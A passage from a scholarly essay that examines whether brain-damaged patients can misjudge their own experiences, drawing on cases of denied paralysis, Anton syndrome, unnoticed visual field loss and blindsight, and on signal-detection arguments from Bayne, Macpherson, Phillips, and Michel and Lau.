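Anton wrote in 1899 of *dunkle Kenntnis*, or dim knowledge, and philosophers and neurologists still disagree about what it is. According to Bayne, some patients know various facts about themselves but have "failed to 'put two and two together'". A patient may realise that she can no longer walk to the shop but not conclude that her leg is weak. Similarly, T.D. acknowledged his paralysis but not what it stopped him from doing. This sort of knowledge isn't hidden, because the patient can state each fact and fails only to draw the conclusion, as healthy people often do.

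This explanation works less well for Marcel's patients. They would have to accept that an examiner in their state couldn't tie a knot, yet miss the very short inference that they couldn't tie one either. A defender could say that these patients have special difficulty revising beliefs about themselves, but then that difficulty would explain most of the denial.

Bayne suggests that in other cases the patient's awareness depends on how someone tests it. His example is a patient with neglect who appears to know about the problem when copying a drawing, but not when asked whether anything is wrong. Speaking activates the left hemisphere, which may draw attention away from the damaged right hemisphere, which holds the information about the deficit. When the patient stops speaking, attention can return and they become conscious of the problem again. Cold water in the ear might have the same effect.

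The general idea fits much of the evidence, including the effects of criticism and of attempting an action, but the part about speech fits less well. Marcel's patients gave both ratings in answer to spoken questions, and A.G. admitted her difficulties aloud while her grip showed no sign of them. Whether patients show knowledge of their paralysis seems to depend on which question they are answering, not only on whether they answer in words.

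If awareness comes and goes in this way, a patient who says "my arm is fine" is wrong about the arm but has no conscious experience at that moment that contradicts the statement. The brain holds information about the paralysis, but this information becomes conscious only when the patient is questioned or tested differently.

In 1995, Edoardo Bisiach and Anna Berti speculated that different conscious states might be "kept separate from one another within the stream of consciousness". As Bayne reconstructs the argument, patients can report most of their experiences and use them to revise their beliefs, but a small, isolated part of the stream represents the paralysis. That part is also conscious, but it can influence the patient only indirectly, which is why the patient's knowledge of the paralysis seems dim. If this is right, some patients have experiences that they can't report.

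Bayne's main objection is that the separation doesn't explain why the knowledge is dim. Bisiach and Berti need to assume that a conscious state cut off from the others would have little influence on thought and action. But we would ordinarily expect the content of a conscious state to be widely available for controlling behaviour, even if the state is isolated from the person's other experiences. Bayne adds that the other two explanations account for dim knowledge without dividing consciousness.

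The second point seems stronger than the first. Someone who believes in isolated experiences will probably deny that being conscious makes a state widely available, and say that availability depends on connections between parts of the brain. Bayne's expectation comes from ordinary experiences, which have those connections. So the objection shows that Bisiach and Berti haven't supported their assumption, but not that it is false. Their proposal also has trouble explaining Marcel's patients, because information that produces a correct spoken rating of the examiner can't be completely cut off from speech.

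Patients could have an undivided stream of consciousness and still be unreliable at introspection, because an experience they overlook could belong to the same stream as all the others. Bayne himself thinks that patients with anosognosia often overlook experiences they have, or fail to notice that they no longer have experiences they once had.

The experiments show that some patients have information about their paralysis that they don't express when asked directly. To show that a patient has an experience they don't report, researchers would need to establish that the patient feels something, such as the arm lying still, and doesn't merely have a stored fact about it. They would also have to ask about that feeling. Most questions in these studies were about what patients could do, so a patient who answered them wrongly wasn't denying an experience.

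The behaviour would also have to be something that unconscious information is unlikely to produce, which rules out a slower response or a shifted grip. Better evidence would come from patients who had just regained awareness and could describe how the arm had felt while they were denying the paralysis. Researchers would still need some way to check those descriptions, since patients who have just learned that an arm is paralysed may reconstruct the earlier feeling from what they now know.

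## What do patients who deny their blindness experience?

Researchers who study paralysis mostly ask patients what they can do. A doctor examining a blind patient is more likely to ask what the patient sees, and the answer is partly about the patient's experience. Anton syndrome therefore looks like a better test of whether brain damage can make people misjudge what they are experiencing.

Anton syndrome is rare. *Insights into Anton Syndrome* (Atallah, Badary and colleagues, 2024) found 72 cases in 64 studies, with stroke the most common cause. Accounts of it go back at least to Seneca, who wrote about a woman who suddenly went blind without knowing it and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark.

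Anton's patient calmly confirmed that she could see the objects in front of her. According to Anton's report, which Bayne quotes in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, she immediately reached out to touch them and made no effort to recognise them by looking. Anton thought she had become an experienced guesser. But someone could guess well and say "yes, I see it" with or without a visual experience, and Anton's description doesn't settle which was true of her.

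Another patient, H.S., a 46-year-old woman left completely blind by strokes on both sides of her brain, said much more about what she saw. *Imagery without perception* (Goldenberg and colleagues, 1995) reports that what she claimed to see often matched something she had just heard or touched. When the examiner jingled some keys, she asked whether it could be a key. He silently moved the keys under the table and asked what the key looked like, and she said it had a big ring on top and a dark key-bit. He then opened and shut a pair of scissors. She recognised them, but said she saw them "only vaguely" and had "guessed a little". After he hid the scissors too, she described the handles and the blades and said she was seeing them.

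*A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (Macpherson, 2010) quotes an exchange in which the examiner hid his face behind a black fan. H.S. said she could see his eyes. She thought he wore no glasses but wasn't sure, and she described a slight tan and a normal haircut. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes another occasion, when she mistook a comb for an exercise book. Asked whether the image might come from her memory, she answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

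H.S. was wrong that there was an exercise book in front of her. Philosophers disagree about whether she was also wrong that she was having a visual experience.

### Do the experiences exist?

Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, used blindness denial to attack the idea that our mental lives are fully open to introspection. Most of us know from shutting our eyes what it is like not to see. This is so obviously different from seeing that we assume anyone who can't see must know it. Churchland thinks this is unjustified, because there may be other ways of not seeing that we are "not equipped to notice".

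Churchland also has to rule out hallucination as the explanation, because a blind patient with vivid mental images could be right about having visual experiences and wrong only about where they come from. In 1983 she granted that these patients sometimes hallucinate, but said that this doesn't explain why they persist in believing they can see. According to Sean Allen-Hermanson, in *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation*, she gave a reason in 2002: the damage that causes the blindness also destroys the areas responsible for visual imagery.

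That isn't true of H.S. She correctly answered questions from Goldenberg's group about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, which suggests she could still picture them. Her strokes had destroyed almost all of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, but a scan showed that small remnants had survived. The researchers think these may be necessary for imagery. They found no earlier case of denied blindness in which the destruction was unequivocally complete.

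Macpherson agrees with Churchland that the patients aren't hallucinating, but for different reasons. She thinks they have no visual experience at all, but confabulate and so judge that they do.

One of Macpherson's arguments compares patients with Anton syndrome to people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who are also blind or partly blind. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have complex and often vivid visual hallucinations, but most aren't fooled by them. In the study she cites, 49 patients (82%) said they were always immediately aware that what they saw was unreal. If vivid hallucinations don't convince these people that they can see, it is hard to see why vague ones would convince patients with Anton syndrome. Control over the images can't explain the difference either, because neither group has it.

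This comparison shows that having images is not enough to make someone believe they can see. But the patients in the Charles Bonnet study were otherwise healthy, while patients with Anton syndrome usually have extensive brain damage. Some patients with Anton syndrome may have lost reality monitoring, the ability to tell images from sight. *Generalized anosognosia, anosodiaphoria, and visual hallucinations with bilateral enucleation* (Rodríguez, Azariah and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who had lost both eyes and had severe damage to both frontal lobes. This patient had visual hallucinations and was unaware of impairments in general. One patient with such widespread injuries is weak evidence, but the case is what we would expect if people mistake hallucinations for sight when their reality monitoring has failed.

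Macpherson's own explanation has the same problem. Many blind people have no visual experience and know it, so a lack of visual experience isn't enough to make someone claim to see. Macpherson accepts that both explanations must include some further fault.

The evidence from the interviews is stronger. H.S. claimed to see the examiner's eyes but couldn't say for certain whether he wore glasses. Her reports also changed with whatever she had just heard and with the examiner's leading questions. If her experiences had changed along with her reports, she would have seen a pair of scissors appear out of nowhere when she heard a snipping noise. Most people would find that disturbing, but H.S. wasn't disturbed.

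Allen-Hermanson replies that mental images are often unstable, indistinct and hard to describe. H.S. told the examiner that she saw "little, only contours", so she could have assumed that he had taken the scissors out of a pocket without her noticing. Macpherson also imagines a patient whose image of a doctor loses its hair when the doctor mentions being bald. Allen-Hermanson points out that no published interview shows a patient accepting suggestions as strange as this. If something such as poor short-term memory stops patients from noticing that their reports keep changing, it could also stop them from noticing that their images do.

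Allen-Hermanson seems to have the stronger argument about H.S. H.S.'s uncertainty about the glasses is what we should expect if she was picturing a face, since people can picture a face without settling whether it has glasses on. The ring and the dark key-bit also suggest an image, because she couldn't have learned their colour or shape from the jingling. But she could have supplied those details from general knowledge of keys. The imagery tests show that she could form images, but they don't establish that she had one every time she claimed to see something.

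If H.S. did mistake images for sight, it isn't obvious that her introspection failed. She was right that she was having a visual experience and that it was weak and blurred. She was wrong to think that it came from an object in front of her, but nobody can learn that by introspection alone. But she also refused to accept that these were only mental images. If picturing a key feels different from seeing one, she misjudged which kind of experience she was having, although she was still right that she was having one.

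Other patients don't describe any images. Michel and colleagues mention a man who couldn't say how many fingers the doctor was holding up and wouldn't guess. When the doctor remarked on his claim to see well, he raised his voice and said, "I can see well!!!" Imagery doesn't easily explain this, because he reported nothing that he might have been imagining. But he was claiming an ability, not describing a particular experience that he could have been wrong about. The best case for Macpherson would be a patient who describes visual experiences in detail and demonstrably can't form images.

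Allen-Hermanson grants that some patients have impaired imagery, but suggests that they may not fully believe what they say. When a doctor challenges them about a particular object, they typically admit the mistake and blame the lighting or their glasses, but still insist that they can see. He takes their readiness to admit mistakes as a sign that they have some awareness of being blind.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Confusion in Acute Occipital Infarcts* describes a woman who felt around her table for objects while denying that she couldn't see, much as Anton's patient had done. She may have known at some level that looking was useless, or she may just have found that touching things worked. She scored zero out of 30 on a cognitive test, although her blindness makes that score hard to interpret. We would also expect someone who sincerely believes they have poor eyesight to admit mistakes.

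Some patients don't admit their mistakes. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who said he saw a white coat when doctors showed him a pair of scissors. Another time he misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had named it correctly. He doesn't sound as if he only half believed he could see. However, nobody tested his mental imagery, and his doctors couldn't rule out delirium.

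H.S. was probably sincere as well. Goldenberg pointed out that a patient who was only trying to conceal her blindness would hardly draw attention to how abnormal her vision was. So half-belief doesn't explain her case well, just as imagery doesn't explain the man who wouldn't count fingers well. Allen-Hermanson doesn't claim that either explanation covers every patient, only that nobody has yet found a patient in whom both can be confidently ruled out. Macpherson may still be right about some patients, but no known case establishes this.

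### How people notice that they have lost sight

Mental images might explain why H.S. thought she was seeing a key, but they don't fully explain why she failed to notice that her sight had changed so much. Michel and colleagues propose that people have to compare what they see with what they expect to see to notice such a loss, and that looking inward isn't enough.

On this account, the brain first forms an expectation of what normal vision would deliver, drawing partly on memory. It then compares this expectation with the incoming signals, and a mismatch produces an error signal. The person then has to take the error signal into account and revise the belief that their sight is normal. If no error signal arrives, the belief stays as it was, which Michel and colleagues sum up as "no news is good news".

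The comparison can go wrong because the brain fills in the missing input with its own images. If the person doesn't recognise these as images, what they seem to see roughly matches what they expect, and there is no error signal. H.S. may be an example. Similarly, healthy people don't notice the blind spot in each eye because the brain fills it in.

A patient may also have no expectation of what seeing should be like, so nothing seems wrong. We may need the same parts of the brain to see and to imagine or remember seeing, so a single stroke could take away both abilities. Michel and colleagues describe a man with achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision, who said that objects of various colours all looked greyish. When told that his colour vision had failed, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. When asked whether it had been difficult to eat colourless food, he said it hadn't, because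 "You just know what color your food is."

That man seems to have described his current experience correctly, since things presumably did look grey to him, but he failed to notice that they had once looked different. The same may be true of people with slowly progressing eye diseases, whose expectations can adjust as their sight worsens, so that poor vision seems normal.

Even if there is an error signal, the patient may fail to revise the belief. Michel and colleagues link this failure to damage to the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, areas involved in monitoring one's own mental states. The few known patients whose Anton syndrome came from damage to the pathways between the eyes and the visual cortex also had frontal lobe damage. In another study, patients who were unaware of a partial loss of sight were more overconfident about their answers to riddles than patients who were aware of it.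 This overconfidence may have existed before the stroke or resulted from it.

The older explanations cover fewer cases. Neglect can't explain why someone overlooks a loss of colour vision or a blind area in the centre of the visual field. Memory loss might contribute in some patients, but most people with Anton syndrome gradually learn that they are blind and don't go back to denying it, which would be odd if they couldn't remember it.

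A framework with three possible points of failure can explain almost any patient after the fact, so it is more useful if it also predicts something surprising. Michel and colleagues predict that patients will notice a partial loss of sight more easily than a total one, because a partly working visual system can still form expectations. This would explain why several patients became aware of their blindness just as their sight began to return. The man with achromatopsia realised what he had lost as his colour vision came back over two months. Ferreira's patient had insisted that he could see when he couldn't identify anything by sight. About a month after the stroke, he could recognise objects held close to his face, and by then he admitted that his vision was poor.

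The timing fits the prediction but could have other causes. People often become less confused in the weeks after a stroke, and these patients keep bumping into things and hearing from doctors that they are blind. A better test would compare patients who regain some sight with patients who don't, after the same length of time.

Churchland, by contrast, writes that patients who recover typically don't notice any improvement and go on insisting that there was never anything wrong with their vision. She gives no figures, and the two accounts may describe different patients. Michel and colleagues list as an open question whether people can fail to notice a gain in vision.

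### Unawareness of partial blindness

Anton syndrome is rare, but many more people lose part of their sight, and a large share of them don't notice the loss.

A stroke on one side of the brain can cause hemianopia, blindness in one half of the visual field. In the studies that Michel and colleagues cite, between 19% and 88% of patients with this condition were unaware of it. Some of this variation may come from when researchers tested the patients. The study with the lowest figure tested them within a week of the stroke, while one that found 62% tested them within 24 hours. The figure also depends on how researchers define unawareness. In another study, 16% of 479 patients didn't complain of the loss, according to the review *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, but some of them may have noticed it.

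These patients rarely confabulate, and they often accept the loss once a test has demonstrated it. An exception is the patient in *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013), who had lost the upper half of the visual field but persistently denied any visual impairment. Images in the blind area still sped up the patient's responses to identical images below it, a sign of blindsight.

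The high rates of unawareness in hemianopia don't necessarily contradict the prediction that people notice partial losses more easily than total ones, because nobody knows what proportion of people who lose all their sight through brain damage are unaware of it. The 72 published cases of Anton syndrome don't provide that proportion, since the review didn't include patients who knew they were blind. Patients with hemianopia can also compensate by moving their eyes and head, so they have fewer failures to learn from.

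This kind of unawareness can occur without brain damage. Macular degeneration, an eye disease common in old age, damages the centre of the retina. In *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central Scotomas In AMD*, Fletcher, Schuchard and Walker questioned 153 people with the disease before testing their sight. With both eyes open, 134 of them had a blind or weak area near the centre of their vision, and 75 of these (56%) were completely unaware of it. They knew they had "bad vision", but they saw no hole in it and couldn't recall things disappearing. People with large blind areas were no more likely to know about them than people with small ones.

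The remaining 59 had mostly inferred their vision loss from what happened to them. Letters vanished while they were reading, and one person who was trying to step on a cockroach lost sight of it until it ran out of the blind area. Only two people ever saw the blind area itself, as a dark patch briefly visible when they woke up.

Pictures of macular degeneration often show a black patch in the middle of a scene. Peli, in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, cites a study in which 76% of 29 patients rejected such a picture from the US National Eye Institute's website. If blind areas don't look black, a patient who says "there is no hole in my vision" may be describing the experience accurately. This supports Levine's view that people have to infer their sensory losses. Bayne's reply that blindness ought to be obvious is more plausible for total than for partial loss of sight.

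Some of the other figures for eye disease are less informative. About half of people with the most common form of glaucoma don't know they have it, but glaucoma begins at the edges of vision and develops over 10 to 15 years. Many of these people may have lost too little sight to notice, so they could be unaware of the disease without misjudging their experience.

Michel and colleagues conclude that introspection can fail to detect drastic changes in experience, and the evidence supports this. But people who miss such a change may still describe their current experience correctly, as the man with achromatopsia seems to have done.

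### Claiming too much experience

Patients who deny their blindness may report visual experiences they don't have, or fail to notice that their visual experiences have stopped. Neither mistake is a false denial of experience. In some circumstances, a person's denial of an experience is more trustworthy if they tend to claim too much experience.

An invented patient says "I see something" 95% of the time when having a visual experience and 80% of the time when having none. This patient's claims to see are nearly worthless as evidence, but their denials are more informative because they deny seeing only 5% of the time when the experience is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. If the prior probability of the experience is 0.5, a denial lowers it to 0.2. A denial from the cautious person, who denies half of their experiences and says no 95% of the time when there is none, lowers it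 only to about 0.34. The cautious person's denials are weaker evidence even though that person has roughly twice the sensitivity (a d′ of 1.6 against 0.8). This assumes that the invented patient's answers depend at least partly on experience, which may not be true of a real patient.

The cases have some indirect bearing on denials of experience. If Macpherson is right about even one patient, a person can sincerely judge that they are having an experience when they aren't. That would refute the strongest claims that introspection is infallible. Anyone who relied on those claims to rule out false denials would then need another argument, but the cases still wouldn't show that false denials happen.

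The framework of Michel and colleagues also suggests one way people could wrongly deny having visual experiences. If people keep their existing beliefs about their sight until something prompts a revision, someone convinced of being blind might go on saying "I see nothing" after some visual experience had returned. Bayne describes a man who insisted that he was completely blind although he could name objects shown in one part of his visual field, but it is not clear whether he had visual experiences.

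## Can people see or feel something they sincerely deny?

In 1991, Hartmann and colleagues reported the case of a patient who insisted that he was blind but could name objects. According to Bayne's retelling in *Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity*, the man traded horses and said he judged them "by their sound and their feel". But an area of about 30 degrees in the upper right of his visual field still worked, and he could name objects, colours and famous faces that appeared there. When the doctors confronted him with this, he still denied having any visual experience and said he identified these things by feel. He wasn't disoriented, and the doctors could find no plausible motive for the denial.

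His explanation of how he did it can't have been right, since nobody can feel a colour. Bayne thinks the most natural reading is that he had conscious visual experiences but couldn't introspect them. On this reading, he was aware of the face in front of him but not that he was seeing it. If so, his denial was false and selective, because nothing suggests that he overlooked what he heard or touched.

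The other reading is that his brain identified the objects unconsciously and the names came to him without any sense of having seen anything. He might well have described that as getting them by feel. Bayne doesn't think the case settles the matter, but he points out that the man used visual information without prompting, which people with blindsight usually don't do. That favours the first reading only if unconscious information can't guide people unprompted.

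A delusion could also produce such a denial. *"I Cannot See"; Inverse Anton's Syndrome* (Chinweuba and Knynenburg, 2025) describes a 46-year-old man who filled in forms and questionnaires while insisting that he was blind. At 21, he had complained of episodes of blindness. Doctors diagnosed a delusional disorder then, and an antipsychotic drug largely cleared up the episodes. A man like this may have normal visual experiences and still say he has none, because his belief that he is blind overrides them. His denial would be false, but it wouldn't show that he had experiences introspection couldn't detect.

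### Blindsight

Researchers have far more evidence about blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly more often than chance to things in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may have been the first experiments, by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues in 1974. They flashed a light in the blind area of a patient called D.B. and asked him to guess where it had been. His guesses matched the light's position closely when he reached out with a finger, but only weakly when he answered by moving his eyes. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, with accuracy well above chance.

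Much of the later argument concerns another patient, G.Y., whose history Phillips gives in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he says he has lost all his vision to the right. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In the laboratory, though, he can sometimes tell with almost perfect accuracy which way something is moving in his blind field.

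Most researchers conclude that G.Y. perceives these things unconsciously, in which case "I saw nothing" is true. Phillips thinks that G.Y. sees them consciously, but that the experience is so faint and so unlike normal sight that he needs a lot of evidence before he will say he sees.

This account relies on a difference between two tasks. In a yes-no task, the target may or may not appear, and the patient says whether it did. In a forced-choice task, the target appears in one of two short periods, and the patient says which. A very cautious patient will often say no in the first task, but caution makes no difference in the second, because the patient only has to pick the period with more evidence.

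In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey measured G.Y.'s criterion in both tasks. It was about 1.87 when he answered yes or no, which is extremely conservative, and about zero when he had to choose which period contained the target. If his sensitivity (d′) to the targets were 1, he would say yes to only 9% of the targets and 1% of the blanks, yet he would pick the right period 76% of the time. He would therefore seem to be perceiving the targets unconsciously.

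If Phillips is right that the evidence behind these choices is itself an experience, G.Y.'s denials are very weak evidence that he experienced nothing. Someone with these figures says no to 91% of targets and 99% of blanks, so a "no" lowers the probability that a target was present only from 0.5 to 0.48.

Phillips argues that G.Y.'s criterion is less strange than it looks, because healthy people also become very cautious when a target is hard to detect. Other patients with similar damage are much less cautious. G.N. and F.B. had completely lost the relevant parts of the primary visual cortex, but they almost always reported with confidence that they saw the targets, and they could draw them. Phillips roughly estimates their criteria at 0.3 and 0.4. G.Y. may be an unusual patient whom researchers have tested more often than most.

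### Static and moving targets

Azzopardi and Cowey had set out to test whether caution could explain blindsight. Comparing two periods gives a person more to go on than judging one, so the same underlying sensitivity should produce a higher d′ in the forced-choice task. In the standard model the relation is:

d′(forced choice) = √2 × d′(yes-no)

After correcting for this, G.Y.'s sensitivity should be the same in both tasks if he uses the same evidence and only his criterion changes.

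Brogaard and Gatzia describe the experiments in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*. In one, G.Y. tried to detect motionless black-and-white stripes at four levels of contrast. At every level he was significantly more sensitive when choosing which of two periods contained the stripes than when answering yes or no, which wasn't true of healthy volunteers. In another, with moving bars or moving clusters of dots as targets, his sensitivities in the two tasks agreed, as the model predicts.

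A difference in caution may well explain G.Y.'s blindsight for moving things, but a fixed criterion, however conservative, can't explain his results with static ones. He seems to have had information about the stripes that he could use to choose which of two periods contained them, but not to say whether anything was there.

Monkeys show the same gap. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques that had damage to the primary visual cortex on one side and answered by moving their eyes. The monkeys were more sensitive in the forced-choice task than in the yes-no task when targets appeared on the affected side of their vision, but not when faint targets appeared on the healthy side. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to something peculiar to G.Y., who has taken part in experiments since his early twenties and knows what researchers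 expect of him.

Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested an explanation that doesn't require unconscious vision. The formulas for sensitivity hold only if a person's criterion stays constant. If it drifts from trial to trial, the answers in a yes-no task become more erratic, and the person looks less sensitive than they are. A forced-choice task avoids this problem because the person doesn't need a criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey found some support for this explanation in how G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous ones.

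Phillips adopts this explanation and proposes a reason for the drift. People may keep their criteria stable by drawing on extensive experience with similar things. G.Y. relies on his good side in everyday life, so he lacks such experience with static things on his blind side. Motion may be an exception, which would explain why the gap disappears for moving targets.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that this is possible but point out that nobody has shown that blindsight patients use their blind field in everyday life, let alone use it more for motion. They suggest that G.Y.'s criterion drifts because he has no conscious experience of the stripes to steady it. He does sometimes experience motion, and his criterion for motion is stable. Their explanation fits the difference between static and moving targets more directly, but it assumes that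 G.Y. doesn't experience the stripes, which is the point in dispute.

Brogaard and Gatzia argue that forced-choice tasks resolve Phillips's worry because bias doesn't affect them. But Phillips accepts that G.Y. can detect and discriminate things, and disputes only that he does so unconsciously.

### Two kinds of threshold

Even if a criterion explained everything G.Y. says, that wouldn't show that he had experiences he failed to report. Phillips treats the criterion as a rule for answering, so on his view the patient has the experience but still says no. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system has to reach before it produces any experience.

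Their argument starts from healthy brains. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but we don't have faint hallucinations of elephants all day. The brain apparently treats activity below some level as noise. In blindsight, this level might be abnormally high relative to the activity that gets through, so that activity strong enough to guide a guess produces no experience. The usual measure of the criterion can't distinguish this from a reluctance to report faint experiences.

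Some evidence suggests that a measured criterion can reflect perception. Michel and Lau cite an experiment in which researchers altered the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice on unpredictable trials. This made the mice either more or less willing to respond but hardly changed their sensitivity. Animals can't adjust a deliberate strategy that quickly, so the effect probably came from what the mice perceived. The experiment shows that perception could affect the criterion, but not that such an effect explains G.Y.'s denials.

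Phillips objects that a second threshold complicates the theory unnecessarily. That would favor his account if the two explained the evidence equally well, but Michel and Lau think they don't. They rely especially on Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed G.Y. weaker targets on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Boredom or general caution can't explain this difference, since the same man was answering in the same session.

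Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, and someone who can't perceive shapes can tell from its colour. Both are right, but what they see is very different. If the experiences on G.Y.'s blind side lack shape and colour, he may be reluctant to call them seeing even when his answers are just as accurate.

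G.Y. also bet money on his answers in that experiment. He placed high bets as often on the blind side as on the good side, but those on the blind side were less closely related to his accuracy. He seems to have known that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right. Michel and Lau take this as evidence that he couldn't introspect the basis of each answer. It is decent evidence of poor introspection, but we would expect poor introspection whether the experience was absent or merely hard to detect.

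In another experiment, Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. striped patterns and told him to pick the place where the pattern had not appeared. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, he wrongly picked its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to find it (64%). *The nature of blindsight*, a review of the dispute, presents his trouble with such tasks as an apparent sign that the information is unconscious.

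Phillips suggests that G.Y. kept picking the place with the stronger evidence unless he was sure he had seen the pattern, which he rarely was. This would produce the observed errors, but it is an odd strategy for someone who has a faint experience in one place and wants to avoid it. However, it is also unclear why someone could use unconscious information to make a slow, deliberate choice but not to pick the other place.

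### Asking the question differently

Phillips expects patients to acknowledge more experience when researchers change the wording, the available answers or the patients' motivation. He also expects awareness and accuracy to rise and fall together if patients keep the same criterion for reporting experience, because both depend on the same conscious evidence. Michel and Lau expect that, for some targets, one will change without the other. They also expect that when patients do report some awareness, it will often be too unspecific to explain their correct answers.

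G.Y.'s responses depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Stoerig and Barth flashed bright white spots in different parts of his visual field and told him to press a button "when you see something". He pressed it for almost none of the spots on his blind side. When they told him to press it "when you are aware of something", he responded across substantial parts of the same region. Weiskrantz had found much the same with another patient, E.Y., who was densely blind when reporting whether he saw a light but had practically full visual fields when reporting whether he was aware of something.

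So when G.Y. said "no" in the first condition, he was not denying all experience. He may have introspected correctly and used "see" to mean something more like normal sight. Phillips himself says that if "something" means an object, G.Y. was right to deny seeing anything.

Whether people deny an experience can also depend on the answers they are allowed to give. Overgaard and colleagues (2008) tested a woman called G.R., who reported no awareness when she could answer only yes or no. They then gave her four options: no experience, weak experience, almost clear experience and clear experience. Phillips reports that her blindsight then seemed to disappear, because whenever she did better than chance she also reported at least a vague experience. It isn't certain how much of her visual cortex had survived, so her remaining vision may have been more normal than G.Y.'s.

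Researchers have mapped the damage in another woman, S.L., more carefully. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) reports experiments in which she judged the orientation, colour, contrast and movement of things in her blind field. In one, she said after each answer whether she had seen the target or guessed. In another, she rated her experience of it on a four-point scale. Phillips points out that her "guesses" in the first experiment corresponded to weak experiences as well as to none, and that she did no better than chance when she reported no experience at all.

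A longer scale might encourage people to claim experiences they don't have, which can be checked using trials on which nothing appeared. S.L. reported no experience on about 99% of these trials in the orientation task and 97% in the task with real movement, so she wasn't saying "weak experience" to please the researchers. In the contrast task, however, the figure was only 70%.

Michel and Lau raise a different objection. S.L. performed at chance in four of the five tasks but reported some awareness more than half the time. They argue that she could often tell that something was there without being aware of the feature she had to judge. They also mention that D.B. sometimes did better under conditions in which he acknowledged no experience at all, which is hard to explain if correct answers depend on awareness.

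Together, these experiments make it very likely that some patients who say "I saw nothing" do experience something. They give less support to Phillips's stronger claim that every correct answer depends on an experience.

The results for G.Y. are also mixed. When Zeki and ffytche asked him to judge the direction of movement, he mostly either reported awareness and did well or reported none and did no better than chance. But in one cluster of 50-trial blocks he did well while reporting no awareness. Phillips thinks G.Y. may have been bored or trying to give the experimenters what they expected. Michel and Lau would say that these are exactly the cases a theory of blindsight has to explain, even if they are rare.

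*Better methods won't achieve consensus*, also by Phillips, argues that improved tests alone can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness. That seems right for the hardest cases, such as G.Y.'s static stripes. The theoretical disagreement matters less when patients change their answer as soon as someone offers them a better word.

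### What patients feel in the blind field

Patients' descriptions suggest why they might hesitate to call it seeing. G.Y. has compared a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background". After confidently and correctly picking out a flickering pattern, he said he had imagined the flicker but hadn't seen it. With very faint targets, he said his awareness score ought to be "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this remark as a sign that some of what G.Y. calls unawareness is really dim awareness, since there can't be degrees of having no experience.

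Some of G.Y.'s abilities are also cruder than they first appear. Alexander and Cowey found that he could distinguish red from blue patches 92% of the time. When he kept his eyes shut until the patch was already on the screen, he scored 48%, no better than guessing. He was apparently responding to how strongly the patch's sudden arrival stood out rather than seeing its colour. If he experienced anything, it may have been only a sense that something had changed. He could truthfully deny seeing red and still have had an experience that helped him answer "red".

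The best evidence that G.Y. has visual experiences comes from comparisons between his sighted and blind sides. Stoerig and Barth adjusted a faint moving texture on his sighted side until he agreed that it looked like a moving bar shown on his blind side. He judged the direction of both about equally well. A hunch that something had happened would be a poor match for a moving texture. But Michel and Lau note that no such match was possible for static targets. As soon as the target on his sighted side had enough contrast to be visible, G.Y. called it simply "visual" and rejected it as a match.

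So G.Y. probably experiences some moving things in his blind field, but it is much less clear that he experiences static ones. This agrees with Azzopardi and Cowey's measurements, in which only static targets produced a gap.

*On the bright side of blindsight* (de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2025) describes a patient with damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides who could detect coloured objects, particularly red ones. This took time and effort, but the patient reported full awareness of the colour. The case doesn't fit the usual division, in which patients with type 1 blindsight have no awareness and patients with type 2 have a feeling without any visual quality. The evidence comes from everyday observation, where it is harder to rule out cues such as brightness. Because the patient reported seeing the colour, the case suggests that colour experience can survive such damage, but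 it doesn't show that anyone had the experience while denying it.

Other patients report something between seeing and not seeing. In the June 2026 slides *Residual visual conscious perception in cortical blindness*, Kronemer quotes people describing "a feeling of seeing" and "a disturbance in the force". One said "I had a sensation but never saw". Another said "My brain is like notifying me that something is going on", but couldn't see what it was.

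Brogaard and Gatzia accept that patients have some awareness of this kind but argue that it is indirect, not perceptual, and lacks the character of conscious vision. Michel and Lau similarly suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of visual processing, such as their own eye movements, and infer from these that something has appeared. On either view, patients are right to say "I didn't see it" but may be wrong to say "I experienced nothing", because noticing one's eyes move or having a hunch is still an experience, even if not a visual one.

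Eye measurements might help find experiences that patients don't mention. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics are a marker of visual conscious awareness and neural processing*, recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades (tiny, involuntary eye movements) in eight patients with partial blindness from brain damage. Before the experiment, the researchers moved a picture around the screen to find a place in the blind field where the patient couldn't see or sense it. They couldn't find one for two patients. During the experiment, pictures appeared on either side, and the patients had to press a key for the red ones. After each block of trials, the researchers asked whether the patients had seen or felt anything.

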